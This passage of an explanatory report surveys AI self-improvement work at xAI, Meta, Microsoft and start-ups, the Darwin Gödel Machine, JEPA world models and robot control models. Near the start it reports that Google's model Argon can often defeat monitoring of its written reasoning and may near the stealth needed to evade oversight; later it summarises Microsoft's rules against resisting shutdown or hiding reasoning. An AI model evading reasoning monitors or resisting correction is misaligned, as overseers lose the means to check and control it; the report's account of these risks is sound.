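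Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on RSI and AI for science, suggested another sign to watch for. He wrote that the "flywheel" of self-improvement speeds up when the team that refines a trained model asks for a share of Argon's capacity instead of raw chips. Like the empty office hours at OpenAI, such a request would be useful evidence, but it would show only that AI had become a valuable assistant.

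The report is less reassuring about whether people could catch a model that worked against them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the level of stealth and situational awareness at which a model could evade human oversight. Google monitors the model's written reasoning and avoids training against those monitors, because that could teach Argon to hide its intentions. Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. He also observes that Google, like its rivals, increasingly relies on overall judgement instead of fixed test results, and he thinks this works only in a company with a strong safety culture.

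In October, FutureSearch put the chance that Google will report crossing one of its research thresholds by the end of 2027 at about 31%.

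## xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the start-ups

Elon Musk expects his company xAI, which makes the Grok models, to automate model development sooner than OpenAI plans to. In March 2026 he said that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" and that "every successive model is built by the one before it", according to the Associated Press. He added that the process wasn't yet fully automated, but he thought it might be by the end of 2026 and would be no later than 2027.

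If a model literally "built" its successor, that would be autonomous self-improvement, which Musk accepts xAI hasn't reached. More loosely, the phrase applies to any developer that uses one generation of models to write code for the next. His remarks include no figure, such as a share of research tasks or a success rate, that would show where Grok falls between the two.

Musk's announcement of Grok 4.5 in June is more specific about where the improvement came from. According to Techlusive's *Elon Musk introduces Grok 4.5 in private beta* (2026), the model has about 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), three times as many as the version of Grok then running on X. xAI also trained it on data from the coding assistant Cursor, including developers' debugging sessions and edits that spanned several files. Developers usually improve AI with bigger models and better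 data, and neither requires an earlier Grok to have done any research. Grok may well have written some of the training code, but Musk didn't credit the gains to it. xAI said its own tests showed the model performing close to Anthropic's Claude Opus, but at the time it had released no benchmark scores or technical report that would let outsiders check the claim.

He also said that the company would deploy a new model every month, each trained from scratch. If each model takes three months to develop, the loop would turn about four times a year rather than twelve. Three models would be in development at once, and because a finished model can only help with work that hasn't been done yet, it could help from the beginning only with the one due three months later.

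By August, Musk was telling the staff of Cursor, which he had just bought for $60 billion, that Grok was well behind its competitors and that Anthropic had a clear lead. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reports that he also told them people would not be able to control AI, so his company had to build technology that controls it automatically before its rivals did. A developer can automate quickly and still be behind, but if Grok already did most of the work of building its successors, one would expect the models to show some sign of it, and Musk's assessment suggests they do not.

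### Meta's early signs

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has sounded less confident over time. In 2025 he said the company was seeing early signs of its AI systems improving themselves. In July 2026 he said agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected.

Both statements can be true. A model that makes another model's code run slightly faster is an early sign of self-improvement, and it takes only one good idea and an automatic check. Before agents could do most of Meta's research, they would have to finish long projects, and OpenAI's results show how often they still fail to do so without help. Zuckerberg's remarks are impressions, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's measurements.

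A personal blog post, *The Loop Is Closing* (2026), describes a December 2025 preprint from Meta whose goal was to build superintelligence using self-improvement techniques. The post notes that the preprint didn't mention safety. One preprint is weak evidence of how a company of Meta's size builds its products.

### What Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" rules out

Until late 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. After the companies renegotiated, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) described the team's goal as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Suleyman wrote that such systems would tend to specialise in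 particular problems and have limited autonomy. His example was a medical system that scored 85% on a set of difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors.

Suleyman bases his case against the alternative on *containment*, which NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026) describes as the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce constraints. He distinguishes this from alignment, which concerns whether the system has good values, and thinks containment has to come first. In his view, self-improvement makes containment much harder because the system keeps changing. A developer would have to keep containing and aligning it after every change, and every other developer in the world would have to succeed at this too.

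A small risk of losing control of each new version can add up over many versions. If each version had a 99% chance of staying under control, independently of the others, the chance that 50 in a row would do so would be 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. The real chances wouldn't be independent. Developers could learn from each version how to control the next, or an undetected fault could pass from one version to all its successors. So the calculation doesn't measure how dangerous the process is, but it shows that a good safety record for one version isn't enough.

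In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Suleyman said "the anti-goal" is superintelligence that is autonomous, can improve itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of humans. Microsoft does not reject RSI altogether, though. When Microsoft launched the team, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Suleyman expected performance gains to come from RSI and said Microsoft was right to be pursuing it too.

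The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read Suleyman as objecting to the combination. Microsoft would then accept AI-assisted improvement and reject autonomous improvement, though Suleyman sets no limit on how much of the research AI may do before human control stops being meaningful.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, is more detailed. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* lists the main restrictions on autonomy. Models may not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals, or hide their reasoning from the people reviewing them. A model that can't complete a task without breaking a rule must fail the task. None of these restrictions would stop a model from writing training code for its successor at a researcher's request.

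One of Microsoft's rules could slow automated research, though. The company won't allow its models to communicate in ways that go beyond ordinary human understanding, whether in their written reasoning or with other agents, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Hundreds of research agents that shared their findings in a dense notation might work faster than agents that have to write in plain language. Microsoft would give up that speed, and Suleyman seems willing to. "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control," he wrote in an essay quoted in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he had made the same point about capability a year earlier, although he calls himself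 an accelerationist.

### Whether Microsoft's practice matches

Microsoft has so far described what looks like ordinary AI development. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, announced seven in-house models in June and described the laboratory behind them as "an organization that can continuously improve, cycle after cycle". The improvement comes from more computing power, better data and better evaluation. Microsoft also designs its models together with its own Maia 200 chip, which he says has already made them 1.4 times as efficient. He doesn't say how much of this work AI does.

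The models only partly fit the promise of specialised AI. Microsoft is building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, which is the kind of project Suleyman has in mind. But MAI-Thinking-1, the flagship of the June release, is a general reasoning model, and another of the seven models is a coding agent. Coding may be a narrow domain, but it is the most important one for building AI, so a company that specialises in it for purely commercial reasons could still develop the tool needed for recursive self-improvement.

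Microsoft had not yet used the code of conduct in training when it published it, so the code had no effect on the models that existed then. Suleyman said it would shape later models after a six-week public consultation (Hindustan Times, *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*). Microsoft also published a first method for testing compliance, which covers 15 basic behaviours. One scenario checks whether a model that has to stop a file transfer does so without also undoing, on its own initiative, the part it has already finished. MAI-Thinking-1 generated the conversations used as sample scenarios, so Microsoft is already using one model to help shape how it evaluates the next. Short conversations are a reasonable start, but they are little evidence of how a model would behave if it ran experiments for a week with access to the company's training systems.

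Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI complicates its position further. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was free to pursue its own superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI, and the companies' agreement gives it early access to OpenAI's best models. If OpenAI automates its research, Microsoft will benefit whatever limits it puts on its own laboratory. Microsoft has also given up little so far by limiting autonomy. In 2025 Suleyman expected his team to need another year or two to produce frontier models, and such limits hold a company back least when its models aren't yet good enough to run its research.

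In an interview summarised by Dataconomy, Suleyman said he saw no self-improving systems yet, but thought that AI might begin to set its own goals and improve its own code within five to ten years. He called for audits, government involvement and early disclosure by any company that gets close. His timetable gave Microsoft years to work out where its limits should be, but such systems may arrive sooner than he expected. Musk's latest date for full automation is 2027.

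### Companies founded on the loop

Some start-ups have made self-improvement their whole business, and several of their founders come from the large laboratories. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) described growing interest from start-ups and the large laboratories.

Recursive Superintelligence has raised more than $650 million within a few months. Its co-founders include the computer scientists Richard Socher, a German who has already built several AI companies, and Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia. Schlak (2026) reports in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that the founders want to create AI that poses its own research questions, solves them and learns from each round. Their approach is inspired by evolution, in which each innovation builds on earlier ones, but they won't say exactly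 how they are pursuing it.

Clune researches *open-ended algorithms*, which look for harder problems by themselves and learn from each one, whereas ordinary software solves only the problems it is given. He compares this to how scientists use the result of one experiment to help choose the next.

Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 with several other leading researchers to start Discovery Loop. The company wants to accelerate and eventually automate machine-learning research and scientific discovery. It plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Google provides backing and computing power, and the investment firms Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding.

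Ricursive Intelligence works on the chip-design loop instead. According to *The Loop Is Closing*, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, both formerly of DeepMind, founded the company. Within two months of its public launch, investors put in $300 million and valued it at $4 billion. How much AI could speed up that loop depends on how much of the cycle is design. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another six to manufacture and test. Instant design would make the loop four times as fast, cutting it from two years to six months, and any further gain would have to come from faster manufacturing or testing.

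Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, has published more of its methods. Its researchers worked with Clune's group in Canada to build the best-known working example of an agent that rewrites itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The "Gödel Machine" in the name refers to a program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed more than 20 years ago. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. In practice, such proofs are infeasible. For instance, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting but confuse it in another, and there is no way to prove mathematically which effect is larger.

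Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which gives the model its tools and organises its work. The first version was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. From there the system repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent is more likely to be picked if it has a high score, and less likely if it already has many working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance.
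2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent then receives this proposal as a programming job and edits its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with ten. The more promising it looks, the more tasks it gets.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

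A new agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. As with AlphaEvolve's database, this preserves lineages that may produce better results only after several generations.

The researchers ran the process for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks, and each round produced one new agent.

| Benchmark | Model that edited the agents | Model used in the tests | Score at the start | Score at the end |
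|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in existing Python software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot: tasks in several programming languages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Among other things, the agents gave themselves better editing tools, better ways of handling long texts, and a form of peer review for their own work.

The language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same through all 80 rounds, so the whole gain came from making better use of abilities they already had. Zhang and colleagues say that language models have probably seen SWE-bench tasks in training, which would raise their scores. But because the models didn't change, this would raise scores at the start as well as at the end, so it doesn't easily explain the rise. Using the same models also limits the method, because better tools can't take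 an agent much beyond what its model can understand. Zhang and colleagues left training a new model to future work because it takes so much computing power.

### Did the agent get better at improving itself?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software also gets better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task too. This isn't necessarily true. They tested it by comparing the full system, in which improved agents can also make changes, with a version in which the original agent made them all. The full system did better. This is the paper's best evidence that the process is recursive, because it suggests that later agents were better editors than the first. The full system also beat a version without the archive, in which each agent built on the most recent one.

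The Polyglot experiment is slightly weaker evidence of recursion than its scores suggest, because the system selected agents for how well their code worked with o3-mini but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit that code. A feature that helps one model may help the other less. This is less of a worry because Zhang and colleagues found that the agents' new features also worked with other models and on other tasks.

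People still chose programming as the goal and picked the benchmarks. The agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parent agents or maintaining the archive.

### Systems that go further

Later researchers have tried to hand over more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses parents. The original favours agents with high scores, but an agent that programs well may produce descendants that don't. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that the newer system judges an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This favours family lines that have been improving, which is closer to what matters for self-improvement. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while working on a software problem instead of waiting until the next round.

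Hyperagents, from 2026, goes further than either. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure by which an agent examines its logs and proposes a change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents lets the system edit that kind of procedure too, with gains in several domains. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, had a similar aim and could alter its own code while running. If a system can improve the way it improves, each round could in principle make later rounds more productive, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on something like this. To establish that it happens, researchers would have to show that the improvements grow from round to round, which benchmark gains alone don't do.

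These projects mostly change the code around a language model. AutoResearch, which the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, changes how a model is trained instead. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the model has improved, and tries again. *The Loop Is Closing* reports about 700 experiments over two days, roughly 20 of which led to improvements that also worked on larger models. Together, these improvements cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

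About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, which is acceptable when each one takes five minutes. This isn't full recursive self-improvement, because the agent improves a small model and not the much larger one it runs on. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that efforts of this kind had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and told Schlak in June that he was about to join OpenAI, thinks AI still lacks two abilities. One is breaking down a goal as broad as "develop a superintelligence" into smaller tasks; people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. The other, which he considers the real gap, is verification. An AI that can't tell whether its latest idea was good may get stuck after the first round. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided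 both problems because people gave it a goal and a test.

Clune thinks that solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refining. He compares self-improving AI today to image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor and few people expected them to get so good so soon. In July 2026 he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. On those numbers, if it hasn't arrived by mid-2028, there is a 44% chance that it will in the following three years. Spread evenly over each period, the chance rises from about 5% a year before mid-2028 to about 18% a year after it, so Clune evidently expects the hardest obstacles to remain until at least then. Yang isn't sure that AI will ever be able to improve itself without people.

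## World models instead of language models: AMI Labs and World Labs

AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AutoResearch all use a language model to propose the next change. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build world models instead.

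AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun warned against expecting a product in three months or revenue in six, because the project "starts with fundamental research". FutureSearch reports that LeCun hopes for industrial use in 2027 and that the company has signed non-binding agreements with the technology group G42.

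### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun doesn't deny that language models are useful. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as telling Wired that they are "becoming really good at generating code" and will probably become more useful wherever code helps. He just doesn't think this leads to human-level intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he called them a dead end at a conference in July, and Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) has him calling them "not a viable path". Together with AMI Labs' own statement of its aims, his argument comes to roughly this:

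1. Language models learn from text, which describes the physical world but gives them no direct experience of how it behaves.
2. Cameras and other sensors do record the physical world, but their data are continuous, noisy and full of details that nobody could predict. Generating whatever comes next works very well for text and badly for such data.
3. To act sensibly, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to, and choose between the results.
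4. It also needs a lasting memory, whereas a language model works within a fixed window of text and doesn't learn from new experience.
5. Language models therefore won't reach human-level intelligence, however good they get at text and code.

Predicting consequences matters most where mistakes can do serious damage. A coding agent can run a faulty program, read the error message and try again, so it can do well without foreseeing the error. An agent that controls the valves in a chemical plant can't experiment like that. AMI Labs wants to work on problems like the chemical plant's, in areas including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.

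The claim about text is weaker than it was a few years ago, because developers now also train their leading models on images and with reinforcement learning. Predicting the next word is only part of how these models learn.

If LeCun is right, recursive self-improvement could still produce a long series of language models that write better code and cost less to run. But each generation would model the physical world as poorly as the last, and progress towards human-level AI would stall. Good's argument would still hold, but developers would need another way to build the ultraintelligent machine it starts from.

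### Learning without predicting pixels

Given a video of a car approaching a fork in the road beside a windblown tree, a model that predicts every pixel has to predict where each leaf will be. If it learns by minimising its average error, and the car is equally likely to turn left or right, it will predict a blur with a faint car on each road. Modern video generators avoid this problem by generating one plausible future, but AMI Labs can still argue that they waste a lot of computation on details such as the leaves.

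LeCun's alternative, which he introduced in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It has three parts. One encoder turns the current image into a *representation*, which is a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for the next image. A predictor takes the first representation, together with the action, and guesses the second. Training reduces the squared distance between the guess and the real thing:

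loss = ‖*P*(*E*(current image), action) − *E′*(next image)‖²

Here *E* and *E′* are the encoders and *P* is the predictor. Since the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, the encoders can omit the leaves. But they must keep the car if its direction matters, and a predictor that gives a single answer will then predict something halfway between left and right.

The model can also reduce its loss without learning anything. If both encoders output the number 7 for every image, the predictor learns to output 7 and the loss falls to zero. Researchers call this *collapse*. In a milder version, the encoders divide every number in the representations by ten, which cuts the loss to a hundredth without improving the predictions.

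Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse:

- They can make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, and not let training adjust it directly. Meta's V-JEPA models learned from video in this way.
- They can train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train only the predictor. A frozen encoder can't collapse, but it also can't learn anything new that the task requires. *LeWAM* (2026) lists two world models that build on existing representations like this.
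- They can add a penalty to the loss. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses one called SIGReg, which is large when all the representations are alike and small when they spread out evenly in every direction. One encoder then does both jobs, and it learns together with the predictor from raw pixels.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses this last method for robot planning, gives the full loss as the prediction error plus λ times the penalty. The weight λ has to suit the problem. If it is too small, the representations may still collapse, and if it is too large, the model may spread them out but predict less accurately.

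### Choosing actions by their predicted results

A JEPA becomes useful to a robot when someone gives it a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. The encoder turns the picture into a representation *g*. The planner then tries out sequences of actions in the model and looks for the one whose predicted representations stay closest to *g*. For a plan of *H* steps, *UniJEPA* (2026) minimises

‖*z*₁ − *g*‖² + ‖*z*₂ − *g*‖² + … + ‖*z*ₕ − *g*‖²

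where *z*₁ is the predicted representation after the first action and *z*ₕ the one after the last. The model gets each prediction by feeding the previous one back into the predictor.

In a toy example, the representation is a single number, the cup's position along a table in centimetres. The cup is at 10 and the goal is 40. The model predicts that a gentle push would move it to 25, a medium push to 38 and a hard push to 55. The squared distances from the goal are 225, 4 and 225, so the robot chooses the medium push. It then checks where the cup actually ended up and plans again, which keeps small errors from building up. A real representation has far more numbers, and nobody knows exactly what most of them stand for.

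This method has trouble with detours. If the cup is behind a box, the arm may have to move away from the goal first, and a sum of distances penalizes each of those steps. Errors also grow as the model bases new predictions on its earlier ones. People often break up a long task by supplying intermediate goals, which means they do some of the planning themselves.

### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

The best-known test of the approach came from Meta while LeCun still worked there. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained first on more than a million hours of internet video, then on only 62 hours of robot recordings from a public dataset called Droid. The robot training used no labels showing which task the robot was doing or whether it succeeded.

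The video training alone gave good results. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 named the right action in 77.3% of clips on a test of motion understanding. It scored 39.7 on a harder test, predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next. That score means roughly that the right answer was among its top five predictions 40% of the time.

After the robot training, the model controlled Franka arms, a common type of research robot, in laboratories it had no data from. It had no training on the tasks and no reward signal, but the researchers supplied subgoals. The arms had to reach for objects, grasp them, and pick them up and place them elsewhere. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, which is impressive for a robot in a new place but too unreliable for factory work.

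Planning with representations is also much faster than planning with video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes for a comparable system that generates pixels. At those rates, planning a 20-action task would take over five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and about 80 minutes with the other system. This supports LeCun's argument about wasted effort, although 16 seconds is still too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling object.

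More recent work tries to cut planning time or make the model more adaptable. *LeWAM*, from October 2026, trains one predictor both to predict what an action would cause and to suggest which action to take. A robot can follow the suggestion immediately or use the world model to improve it first. The model also learns from clumsy demonstrations, since a failed grasp still shows what happens when a gripper closes in the wrong place.

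LeCun has also worked on the memory problem. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method that LeCun developed with Wang and two other colleagues at New York University. If an object turns out to be lighter than the model predicted, the model adjusts while planning, without waiting for another round of training.

None of this yet shows that a JEPA can beat the best language models at a task both can do. In October, researchers with links to AMI Labs reported that a JEPA with 109 million parameters had beaten Qwen2.5-72B, a language model several hundred times its size. FutureSearch points out that the researchers used their own measure and that Qwen2.5-72B isn't a frontier model. Another October result was a higher success rate for a Franka robot arm, but the researchers used their own laboratory's benchmark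 and compared the arm with vision-language-action models, a type of robot model that grew out of language models, rather than with frontier systems.

### World Labs and scenes that people can see

World Labs takes nearly the opposite view of pixels. Its co-founder Fei-Fei Li led ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the deep-learning boom. The company works on what Li calls *spatial intelligence*, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Its first commercial product, *Marble* (2025), turns text, photographs, video or a rough layout into a three-dimensional scene that people can edit and export.

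The newer model, from September, differs from a JEPA in almost every respect. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that learned from text, images, video and 3D data together, and that generates new views of a scene. Like a language model, Atlas continues from a context the user provides, but every image in that context has a position in space. A user can place a photograph of a kitchen at one point and a photograph of a garden at another, and Atlas generates the rooms between them.

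The same ability can be a fault in robotics. In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas produces an aerial view from one ground-level photograph. The garden in the photograph is accurate, but Atlas makes up everything else. With a second and third photograph, the cottage and the main house become accurate too. An invented house may suit a film-maker, but a robot that practises in one risks learning something useless, as SIMA 2 does in Genie 3's worlds.

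A consistent scene also isn't enough for planning, because it gives the position of the cup but not what will happen to the cup when something hits it. World Labs seems to be working on this. According to its *Research & Insights*, in July it bought SceniX, a robot simulation company, and published a method for copying a real place into a simulator, training a robot there, and returning the robot to the real place.

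"World model" therefore covers rival designs. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports that Pascale Fung, who directs research and innovation at AMI Labs, argued at a conference in July that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models. A university in Abu Dhabi has since released PAN 2, a compromise that predicts changes in a representation, as a JEPA does, but then turns the result back into video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

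| Design | What it predicts | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | The representation of the next observation | Only numbers, unless someone adds a decoder |
| PAN 2 | A change in the representation, then the matching video | Video |
| Atlas | New views of a scene | Images, video and 3D models |

The last column matters for AMI Labs' promise of "controllable and safe" systems. People can watch a generated video of a robot's plan and notice that the robot knocks over a lamp. A JEPA represents the predicted outcome as numbers, which may include the lamp, or the encoder may have discarded it as an unimportant detail. AMI Labs says its systems will plan subject to safety guardrails, but a guardrail can protect only things that the representation includes.

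World Labs no longer operates independently. AMD, which designs AI chips, agreed in September to buy it for about $8.2 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 13 November, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). Li became AMD's chief scientist. She wrote that World Labs needed to get "closer to the hardware", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. AMD expects her team's research to help determine the design of its future chips.

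### GPT-6 Astra and unfamiliar games

Researchers can test LeCun's argument. If language models can't model consequences, they should do badly in an unfamiliar environment where they have to learn how things work. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of such environments. They are abstract, turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them, but when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half a percent.

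In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 using the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize uses this software to run every developer's model under the same conditions, and Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize also ran Astra on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, and it scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the higher score. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

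Astra's notes are harder for LeCun to explain than its score, because they show that it modeled consequences and used the model to plan. It turned each game into what ARC Prize calls a compact symbolic world model, with objects, coordinates, rules and a plan written in a shorthand it made up as it went along. With the second harness, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't just trying everything. When ARC Prize also let it write code, Astra built small simulators of the games, and in one game it wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw.

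On its "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the other. The model was the same both times, so nearly all the difference came from how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep. LeCun is evidently right that memory matters a great deal, but OpenAI supplied enough memory for these games with software around the model, without a new architecture.

Supporters of world models can fairly reply that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A note that puts the player at position (24, 20), facing west, captures everything relevant about the player, but no note could do the same for a wet towel. AMI Labs' central claim is about continuous, noisy data with unpredictable details, and ARC-AGI-3 contains hardly any such data.

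This reply keeps the claim about sensor data but gives up the broader claim that systems built on language models can't form a model of an unfamiliar environment or plan with it. That broader claim is hard to maintain after Astra. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns the physical world. A fair test would have both kinds of system control the same robot arm on tasks that neither developer chose.

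### World models inside the loop

AMI Labs wants to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan. It doesn't list AI that builds its own successor among its aims. World Labs wants to build models that perceive, generate and reason about virtual and physical worlds. Neither company rejects recursive self-improvement in describing its aims. LeCun objects to the language models on which the present self-improvement loop runs. Neither company explains how far its own researchers rely on AI coding tools, but LeCun's praise for such tools suggests that he has no objection in principle.

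A language model that is good at code can help build a JEPA without understanding the physical world itself. So even if LeCun is right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, the companies that own the best ones could still reach it first by using them to develop something else.

The obstacle is the lack of a reliable score, which also limits AlphaEvolve. An agent that searched for the JEPA with the lowest prediction error would soon find an encoder that gives the same output for every input, which makes the error zero. Penalties such as SIGReg prevent this, but the error still depends on what the encoder represents, so a lower error doesn't show that one model has captured more about the world than another. The real test is whether a robot succeeds at its task, which is slow to measure. A hundred attempts at five minutes each take more than eight hours, enough time for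 AutoResearch to run about a hundred complete experiments on a small language model.

Good simulators would shorten the test, and World Labs is trying to build them. If success in a generated kitchen reliably predicted success in a real one, an agent could test thousands of robot models overnight. Google DeepMind's robot trials with Veo are an early sign that simulated tests can be used to rank models.

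## Embodied intelligence: robot developers and China's programme

AMI Labs and World Labs treat robots as one use for their world models, whereas developers of embodied intelligence start with the robot. Some believe that AI needs a body to become generally intelligent, because it has to learn, as a child does, from what happens when it pushes things. Others argue on economic grounds that much of the work people pay for is physical, and AI that only writes and calculates can't do it. That argument would hold even if a chatbot became generally intelligent first.

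When the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced its first model, π0, in 2024, it argued more narrowly that AI has to be embodied to gain the versatility that people show in the physical world. This argument does not address whether AI needs a body to do mathematics or write code. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was seeking at least $1 billion in October, at a valuation of about $20 billion. Its backers include OpenAI, which therefore has a stake in robots as well as in automated research.

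### From a picture to a movement

Physical Intelligence builds *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and an instruction and output motor commands. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a model that already understood images and text and trained it to produce robot actions. In one test, researchers put photographs of celebrities on a counter and told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. It succeeded because the model had learned what she looks like from the internet, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data it had used to learn how to move a can.

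The company's π0.7, from April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a network that began as Gemma 3, a Google model that reads images and text, so even this robot developer builds on a language model. As Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe it, the model controls a robot like this:

1. It receives pictures from up to four cameras, some of them from the last few seconds, and the positions of the robot's joints.
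2. It receives a task, such as "clean up the kitchen", and the current step, such as "open the fridge door". Another model or a person chooses the step.
3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The picture shows details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the next 50 motor commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
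5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces new ones from new images.

In mathematical terms, the model learns

*p*(next 50 commands | recent images and joint positions, prompt)

and training makes the commands in its examples more probable. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into one plausible movement, so it doesn't produce an average of conflicting examples.

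Physical Intelligence calls the image generator a world model. Unlike a JEPA, it predicts pixels, and the robot uses the generated images as hints instead of comparing many possible plans.

### Learning from bad attempts

Many of π0.7's training examples come from people steering a robot by remote control. The model also learned from earlier models' attempts, human corrections, public robot datasets, first-person videos filmed by people, and material from the web.

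Some of these examples show a robot doing badly, so people score attempts from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes. The prompt includes those labels and the time the attempt took. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies a fast attempt with a score of 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, the researchers trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry-folding data, and on all of it. Models trained with labels kept improving as poorer data was added, while those trained without labels could get worse.

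The company's method for learning from practice is called Recap. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, first train a second network to predict how much longer a task will take. The advantage of a short stretch of movement is then, in simplified form:

advantage = predicted time before − time spent − predicted time after

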